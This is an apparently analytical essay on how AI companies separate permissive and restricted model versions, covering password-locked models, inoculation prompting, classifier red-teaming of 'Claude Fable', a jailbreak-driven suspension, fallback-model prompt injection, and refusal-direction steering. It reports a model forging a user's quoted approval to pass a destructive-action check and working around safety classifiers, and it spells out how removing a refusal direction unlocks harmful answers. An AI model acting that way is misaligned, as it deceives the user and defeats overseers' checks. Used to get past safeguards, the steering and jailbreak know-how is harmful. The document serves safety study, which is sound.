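Those wrong keys are a weak test, because nobody would try to get in by guessing. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys. Liu and colleagues did not report trying jailbreaks or further training, either of which might produce the locked answers without the key. Their results show that a model can learn to recognise a key, but do not show how well it withholds the knowledge from someone who tries to get it without one.

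Password-locked models give better evidence on that point, because their makers tried to recover the abilities they had locked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety testers could find hidden abilities in a model. They trained models of about 7 billion weights to give strong answers when a password was present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn the right one.

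The locked models performed poorly without the password, but a little further training undid the lock:

- In tasks that called for long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.
- In multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples.
- When the researchers had no good examples and could only reward correct answers, they recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.
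- In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

Even when each subject had its own password, training on examples from one subject often unlocked others. If a company approves customers field by field, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity and biology, a customer who has the password for one field and can fine-tune the model might unlock other fields too.

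An ordinary chat user cannot run that kind of training. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not design their locks to resist jailbreaks, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting also easily recovers abilities from password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a technique that recovers part of a locked ability without the password or further training. Researchers are building stronger locks, partly to test recovery methods properly. *Towards Robust Model Organisms* adds one training stage that makes its model more resistant to prompting and another that makes it more resistant to retraining.

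### A password in the prompt and a login on a server

A trained key is a string of text in the prompt that the network has learned to detect, and the network has no information about who supplied it. With a login, software outside the model looks up the customer's account and decides which version to run.

| | Key that the model recognises | Login that a server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies it | The network, from the text | Separate software, from an account record |
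| What it establishes | That someone has the key | That someone has access to a particular account |
| How to revoke it | Retrain the model with a new key | Change the setting for one account |
| What happens if it leaks | Everyone who obtains it gets the permissive mode | One account is exposed until the company or its owner closes it |
| What happens if the weights leak | The key still works | The check is gone |

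Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key can leak and that keeping it fixed is a problem. In the cost formula from the first section, a leaked key brings p close to 1 and F close to 0 for everyone who receives it. N stays high until the company retrains the model. If customers share one key, monitoring is also less useful, because the company cannot tell from the key which customer leaked it.

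A written statement of approval is poor evidence of permission, even when no outsider is involved. During internal use at Anthropic, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 got past the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. A button that records approval outside the conversation would have been harder to fake. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

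A company can combine the two methods by having its server check the login, delete any copy of the key from the customer's text, and then add the mode prompt or key itself. The customer never needs to see the key, and the company can end the access by no longer adding it. Zhang and colleagues' reviewed interfaces work roughly this way. A user might still persuade the model to reveal its instructions, or get the permissive behaviour without the key.

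### Does the permissive mode change the default?

Teaching a model to be permissive in one mode can make it more permissive in others. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given a config in its prompt setting out what was allowed, produced helpful but forbidden content in 0.8% of its responses. After fine-tuning on examples of good responses to many configs, it did so in 13.3%. Its helpful and allowed responses also rose, from 32.8% to 55.7%.

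A second stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, can remove much of this spillover. It cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that contained forbidden content from 17.2% to 5.2%, which was still higher than the 2.0% with only a config in the prompt. The model's average score on general safety tests was 98.69% before training and 98.72% after, so the spillover showed up mainly when the model had to tell a permitted risk from a forbidden one.

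Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting aims to prevent this. During training, developers add a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt. They leave the prompt out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way very rarely showed the unwanted trait by default.

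However, the trait was still there, and prompts other than the one used in training could bring it back. A model inoculated with an instruction to be malicious also misbehaved under similar prompts. Some misbehaviour returned even when the system prompt only mentioned writing code, including when it asked for *secure* code. If a company has two modes, users could therefore enter the permissive one by accident, even if the model behaves well by default.

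Work in 2026 has tried to narrow the set of prompts that have this effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the training prompt with an adapter, partly to leave fewer unexpected triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the prompt but adds examples that include the prompt and show the model behaving well. This substantially reduced the unwanted trait when the prompt was present, while preserving the traits the researchers wanted to teach. In another variant, they trained the model to show the unwanted behaviour only when the prompt also contained a password, and the behaviour then appeared mainly when that password was present. The paper suggests that this could become a safeguard in deployed models, though a company using it would still have to keep the password secret from users.

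## How hard is it to get past a classifier that separates identical weights?

A user may be able to rewrite a mode prompt but cannot edit a classifier, which runs on the company's servers, so the user has to get a request past it. Claude Fable is the best case for measuring how hard that is, because classifiers are nearly all that separates it from Claude Mythos. In the tests described below, nobody found a universal jailbreak, although skilled testers made partial progress within days. In June 2026, a much smaller bypass led the US government to restrict both products.

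### What a successful user would gain

Anthropic built one of its hacking tests with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The model receives 50 categories of crash from Firefox 147 and tries to turn them into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets five attempts at each category, 250 in all. Mozilla has since patched the flaws. The test also leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines malicious code, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over someone's computer.

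| Model, with safeguards off | Full exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 |
| Opus 5 | 131 |
| Opus 4.8, the fallback model for cybersecurity | 22 |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives the last figure as 8.8%. On this test, the network behind Fable 5.1 succeeds about eleven times as often as Opus 4.8, the model that answers in its place. Opus 4.8 produced no exploits with its own safeguards on.

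At launch, Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable redirects to it. That was nearly true in this test. Opus 4.8 rarely finished an exploit, though it got at least partial control of the program in 68.8% of trials.

Models differ much less in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In another test in Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models, a model has to find new flaws in open-source software and exploit them. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. A user who gets past the classifiers mainly gains help with turning a flaw into an attack.

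### How Anthropic sets the classifiers

Anthropic modelled Fable's cyber classifiers on its earlier "constitutional classifiers", which are trained on examples based on a written constitution, as in the August biology update. When the rules change, developers can retrain the classifier without altering the main model's weights.

In July Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers use:

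- Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Such work helps attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic wants Fable to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing. Security professionals do this work every day, so its legitimacy depends on who is asking and who has authorised it. Fable blocks it because Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to limit it to known good users.
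- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic lets many of these requests through but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use includes debugging, patching known flaws and analysing logs. Any blocks here are likely to be mistakes.

The low-risk requests that Fable blocks fall within its safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and gives 90 to a request for ransomware and 50 to a request to check one's own code for flaws. If the company blocks everything above 70, the classifier blocks the ransomware request and allows the code check. But a user who disguises the ransomware request well enough to lower its score to 60 gets it through. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would block the disguised request, but it would also block the code check. A lower cut-off gives a larger safety margin,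 and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models.

A wide margin affects many honest users because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks will be mistakes. A second classifier that re-examines what the first one flags can remove many of these mistakes, which is another advantage of Fable's two-stage design.

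The margin also affects how much a jailbreak achieves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three degrees of success. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier that it blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. With a wide margin, more of the jailbreaks people find should be minor.

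When nobody tries to disguise a request, the classifiers catch nearly everything. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. However, they did so after an average of 27 turns, presumably because the early stages of writing an exploit look much like ordinary debugging. 10a Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the classifiers, similarly found that they responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of the pieces had appeared together.

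### What testers achieved, and with how much effort

For most of the tests on Fable 5, Anthropic supplied realistic offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or exploiting a vulnerability. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would more likely be due to the safeguards than to a lack of ability.

The testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models. Anthropic also contracted two firms, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs. Some of the testers attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, which was Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

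| Tester | Target and access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Stand-in for Fable 5, without API access | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two tasks completed |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5, without API access | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards, with manual and automated methods | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
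| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5, with the ability to rewind after a block | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| 10a Labs | Mostly the stand-in for Fable 5 | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1, with manual and automated prompts | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
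| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 questions and 24 samples of flawed code | Useful answers to two questions; no working exploits |

The few attempts that succeeded on either version each worked on particular tasks and took considerable effort. With Fable 5.1, a weaker model had to supply the critical steps.

The bug bounty is weaker evidence than its 1,000 hours make it seem. Most of the effort went into attacking the stand-in, and the probe on Opus 4.8's activations differs from the one on Fable's. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block and try something else, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could. The bounty still gives a rough idea of cost. If participants' time is worth $100 an hour, the public contest used about $100,000 of labour without finding a universal jailbreak.

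With a few skilled testers and the right tools, the UK AI Security Institute evidently got further than the large public contest, in much less time. Its testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. Anthropic had expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The Institute was still improving its method when Fable 5 launched. It warned against using these times to rank Fable's safeguards against those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

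Anthropic compared models using an automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that tries to steer another model through a task. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic considers that 5% a small concern because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. It later revised the test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

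Zero successes also put an upper limit on the success rate. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs, that limit is about 0.045%, or one success in 2,200 attempts. In the cost formula from the first section, such a low p would make each success expensive even if a single attempt cost almost nothing. But the calculation covers only prompts like those the firm tried. An attacker would pay to find a new method, which could have a much higher success rate.

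Contracted testers also have permission to attack, so unlike criminals, they do not have to worry about losing accounts or facing the police. Attackers are also limited in what they get, since none of Gray Swan's 100 plainly harmful questions produced a useful answer. The two useful answers came from the 100 questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

Classifiers can also fail without anyone trying to trick them. During Anthropic's internal use, the 5.1 model occasionally worked around restrictions, including safety classifiers. An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by theft.

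The FAR.AI estimates from the first section suggest that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are both much stronger than those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but lower bounds can't show which of the first two has stronger safeguards.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the 5.2 versions also differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports improvements in coding and reasoning, so the classifiers now guard a more capable model. The results for 5.1 may not apply to 5.2, because the first-stage probe depends on the activations of the model it monitors.

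### The June 2026 suspension

People began claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5 almost as soon as it launched on 9 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered one hacker's claim to have done it with a prompt, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. A report by researchers at Amazon had far greater consequences. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

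The US government learned of the report of a bypass in Fable 5 and applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the vetted defenders who had access to Mythos.

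Anthropic sent senior safety staff to meet the Commerce Department. Willison, a programmer who blogged about the dispute, was pessimistic about a quick return. He quoted Axios's conclusion that one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, although "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible".

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Poireault reported that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

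There are good reasons to see the bypass as serious. Amazon's researchers found it within three days of the launch, even though Anthropic had put its strongest safeguards to date in place. It worked on several vulnerabilities, and one result included exploit code, which Fable should block under Anthropic's rules. Fable's network is also much more capable than those of other public models, so a technique that gets it to look for flaws might find ordinary ones in one program and, in another, flaws that no other public model could find.

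Anthropic argues that the technique reached only borderline behaviour inside the safety margin. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Other results also suggest that finding flaws was not what set Mythos apart. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. By September, Anthropic was letting every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

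The evidence favours Anthropic's view of what Amazon obtained, but it is weaker on what the technique might have obtained with more time or harder targets. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and does not say how much direction it gave the other models. A model recognises a flaw more easily when it has been pointed toward it. Anthropic also cites one outside assessment, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

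### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The difficulty in June arose partly because companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and had published a first version by 4 July. That day, Mitchell (2026) described it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks.

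The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
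3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score zero.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scoring understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak is hard to fix or exposes a major new flaw in widely used software.

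Capability gain has a special role. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Applied to the Amazon report, the axes give roughly this result:

| Axis | The technique in Amazon's report |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker public models could produce the same results |
| Breadth | Above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
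| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain, because one demonstration of an exploit is not a complete attack |
| Discoverability | Low if Amazon kept the method confidential, but higher if others could find it as quickly |

On Anthropic's account, the incident therefore rates CJS-0, and the last three rows do not affect the rating. A government official who suspected that the same technique could find flaws that other models cannot would give it a positive score on the first axis, and then the other three would count. Under the framework, the two sides would need to settle whether anyone can use the technique to get something that weaker models cannot provide. An assessor would have to try it on harder targets to find out.

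Severity also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it means one company's safeguards can matter less because another company releases a capable model with weaker safeguards.

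Anthropic has not found evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to weaponize, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A narrower technique could still do considerable damage without meeting that definition.

Anthropic now also lets security researchers submit suspected cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and to begin deploying initial countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind. In the cost formula, a faster response lowers N, the number of times an attacker can use a method before it stops working.

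### When the fallback model answers

When a classifier redirects a request, a different model does the rest of the work, and that model can have its own weaknesses. This matters most for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a file. The victim is usually the agent's user.

Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models reports which model was answering when such attacks succeeded. These results exclude Anthropic's separate probes for detecting prompt injection.

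| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share handled by Opus 4.8 | Successes against Opus 4.8 | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 runs | 4 in 5,471 runs |
| Adaptive attacker, coding | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 requests |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, coding | About 64% | All the successes | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Adaptive attacker, computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |

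The fallback made no noticeable difference with the fixed attacks, which Gray Swan had collected from public contests. It made a large difference in coding, where Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The first version of the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%. Opus 4.8 produced the response in every successful attack in both coding tests.

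The test cannot show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all those attacks if it had handled every request itself, because the classifier did not choose at random which requests to send to Opus 4.8. The requests it sent looked more like cyberattacks, so they may have contained the more dangerous injections. Still, Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor result against the first attacker, compared with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, almost entirely to the fallback. Attacks succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5, which never fell back in that test.

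The prompt injection probes reduced the success rates to 2.05% for the first attacker and 12.80% for the stronger one. Both attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on those same scenarios, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Anthropic says it is working on how its different classifiers interact.

The fallback also affects how well the product behaves when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* infers that Fable would be about as well aligned as Mythos, but this holds only when the network they share generates the response. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic repeated part of its behavioural audit with the safeguards on, using about 720 simulated investigations for each model. Fable 5.1 could fall back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, or to Opus 5 for biology and AI research. Mythos 5.1 ran without cyber classifiers, and its remaining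 classifiers could stop a conversation but not switch models.

Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on several measures. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models, which are less aligned and sometimes take worse actions after they take over. They are also less capable, so their lapses give a malicious user less help. Another factor may be that a Mythos 5.1 conversation stops after a block, which leaves the model no further chance to misbehave. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on forbidden hacking, as expected without cyber classifiers.

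Anthropic could use a newer fallback model for cybersecurity, but that model would also be better at hacking. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first coding attacker, which succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5. But Opus 5 also wrote 131 Firefox exploits, while Opus 4.8 wrote 22. Blocking the request avoids this problem, and Anthropic made that the default for developers using Fable 5 through its main API. Developers then get no answer unless they have set up another model to provide one.

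## How small is the internal difference, and can steering cross it?

The classifiers around Claude Fable control which of the model's answers reach the user, without changing the network itself. A steering vector instead changes the network's activations while it processes a request. Steering experiments show that the internal difference between refusing and answering can be small. In 2024, researchers made 13 open models far less likely to refuse harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore move it from refusing to answering very easily, but users of hosted products such as Fable cannot edit them.

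### How steering works

The simplest way to build a steering vector is to compare the model's activations on two sets of inputs:

1. Run the model on both sets, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and record the activations.
2. Average the activations for each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model handles a new request, replace its activations x with x + m·v. The number m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes the other way.

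Suppose a model, whose activations are just two numbers, refuses whenever the second is above 6. Two requests that it refuses produce (2, 7) and (4, 9), which average (3, 8). Two harmless requests that it answers produce (2, 2) and (4, 4), which average (3, 3). The steering vector is (3, 8) − (3, 3) = (0, 5).

| Request | Activations | Change | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit request that the model would answer | (3, 4) | Add half the vector, (0, 2.5) | (3, 6.5) | Refusal |
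| One of the harmless requests | (4, 4) | Add half the vector, (0, 2.5) | (4, 6.5) | Mistaken refusal |
| Harmful request | (3, 8) | Subtract the whole vector, (0, 5) | (3, 3) | Answer |
| Harmful request | (3, 8) | Add an unrelated vector for a friendlier tone, (4, −3) | (7, 5) | Answer |

A company could make a restricted version by adding the vector, as in the first row, and a permissive version by leaving it out. The second row shows the downside for honest users. The last row shows that steering for a harmless purpose can also stop the model from refusing a request, if the vector happens to point partly away from refusing.

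Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and no single one turns refusal on or off. Researchers therefore had to test whether refusal depends on something as simple as one direction.

### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, steering seemed able to cross the internal difference. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used separate examples to choose the one that controlled refusal best.

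Erasing the chosen direction from the activations, which in the invented model would mean holding the second number at zero, made the models comply with harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers also built the erasure into the weights, which has the same effect, and tested it on 159 harmful requests from the standard benchmark HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered harmfully.

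| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

After the refusal direction was removed, the Qwen models went from answering fewer than one request in ten to answering about four in five. The Llama 2 models still refused most requests when they had their default system prompt, which contained explicit safety guidelines. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the gap between the families, which may also respond differently to system prompts in general. A system prompt can therefore restrain some models even without the refusal direction, but someone running their own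 copy can leave the prompt out.

The models lost almost no general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

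This supports the view from the first section that refusal training mostly withholds abilities rather than removing them. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They also did not know whether their direction represented refusal itself or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### More than one direction

Later research found a more complicated structure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, so it contains infinitely many. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still registered the request as harmful.

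Zhao's result is useful to a company that sells two versions. If the signal for harm remains when the model no longer refuses, a probe on the activations may still detect the harmful request. Fable's first-stage classifier is this general type of probe, but nobody has published a test of whether it uses the same signal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They included refusals for safety, such as those involving hate speech or help with crime, and refusals of questions too incomplete to answer or tasks the model could not perform. The researchers calculated a direction for each kind and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close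 to perpendicular.

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. It refused more harmful requests and also mistakenly refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The original finding therefore holds up fairly well for safety refusals, which separate a restricted version from a permissive one, even though refusal as a whole involves more than one direction.

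These results also show a weakness of using steering to build a restricted version. A company that wants to block exploit writing but allow code review needs to treat two similar requests differently, and adding a refusal vector to every conversation makes the model more reluctant in general. The company would do better to add the vector only when something else, such as a classifier, has flagged a request to block.

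### Few weights and the first few words

The difference also looks small in the weights. Wei and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that matter for safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They looked at individual neurons and at ranks, the simple components that add up to a matrix of weights. Arditi and colleagues report that removing a set of these safety-critical parts weakened the model's safeguards but preserved its usefulness. They also cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights.

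Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens a model writes, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment. A language model writes one token at a time and bases each on everything before it, so the first few words can determine whether it answers. A response that begins with an apology usually becomes a refusal, and one that begins as an answer tends to continue as one.

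More recent work on steering fits this account. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering vectors built for harmless purposes made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. They also made the model's activations for harmful requests more similar to those for harmless ones.

Ordinary post-training produces such small differences partly because pretraining has already given the model dangerous knowledge and many examples of people declining to help. Post-training only has to connect the two, so that a dangerous request leads to a refusal.

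Training also changes a model most where its predictions are worst. When developers train a model to imitate an example, the penalty for each part of the text is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that part. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance of opening its response with "I can't help with that", but a 90% chance of producing the rest of the refusal after that opening. The penalty is about 4.6 for the opening and 0.1 for the rest. Training on this example therefore acts almost entirely on the opening, and its effect shrinks once the model has learned to produce that opening.

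Developers also have reasons to keep the change small. They want the model to stay good at everything else, and in reinforcement learning they often penalise it for drifting far from its starting point. The difference ends up small when developers reward a model for refusing without also training it to withstand changes to its activations or weights, so it is not inevitable.

### Steering as a product feature

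Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used to offer steering as a service called Ember. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could search for a model's internal "features", turn them up or down, and save the result as their own variant of the model. The company found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* introduced the service for that model. The company has deprecated the interface, according to a note added in February 2026.

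A service like this lets customers change a model's style without retraining it. But the last row of the invented example suggests that a customer who only wants a different style could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether this happens in practice. They gave 100 harmful requests in ten categories to open models from several families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. They steered the models with vectors they had not designed to affect refusal. Some vectors pointed in random directions, and others represented ordinary concepts and came from Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful, counting incoherent text as safe.

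The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request, and that steering with concept features raised it a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The revised abstract lowers the range to between 1% and 13% and describes random and concept-feature vectors as comparably harmful. The revision keeps the main finding, but the effect is about half as large as first reported.

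The features that weakened refusal most had innocent meanings. One represented "brand identity", which a marketing team might reasonably want to amplify. Korznikov and colleagues applied it through Goodfire's public service at the default strength, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with two harmful requests. In one case, the model helped after first writing that it would not really do so.

The strongest single feature unlocked fewer than half of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked on one request often failed on another, even in the same category. This makes an accidental bypass less useful to an attacker, but it also makes features hard for a company to check in advance, because a feature that looks safe on one set of requests may unlock requests in the next.

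### Later tests and possible fixes

Other researchers have since found similar effects with different vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple, well-known jailbreaks.

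On harmful requests without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with a jailbreak, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. In one of the worst cases, steering Qwen 14B toward "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. For example, steering toward the risky-sounding trait of coordinating with other AI systems made the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

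A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. In five of the six models, the correlation between that overlap and the change in unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the jailbreaks. Vectors pointing toward refusal made the model safer, and those pointing away made it less safe. The smallest model showed no such pattern. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones were more sensitive to the overlap. This raises concern about still larger models, but the study tested none above 32 billion weights.

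A possible fix is to remove the overlapping part of the vector and keep the rest. In the invented example, the friendlier-tone vector is (4, −3). Its second number is the part that opposes refusal, so the corrected vector is (4, 0). Adding it to the harmful request at (3, 8) gives (7, 8), and the model still refuses, now in a friendlier tone. When Li and colleagues corrected real vectors this way, it consistently reduced the vectors' effect on safety.

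*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* develops the idea further with a method that searches for the harmful part of a vector while keeping the steering effective and limiting mistaken refusals. The method substantially reduced the loss of safety across several models and steering purposes, including under types of attack not used to find the correction.

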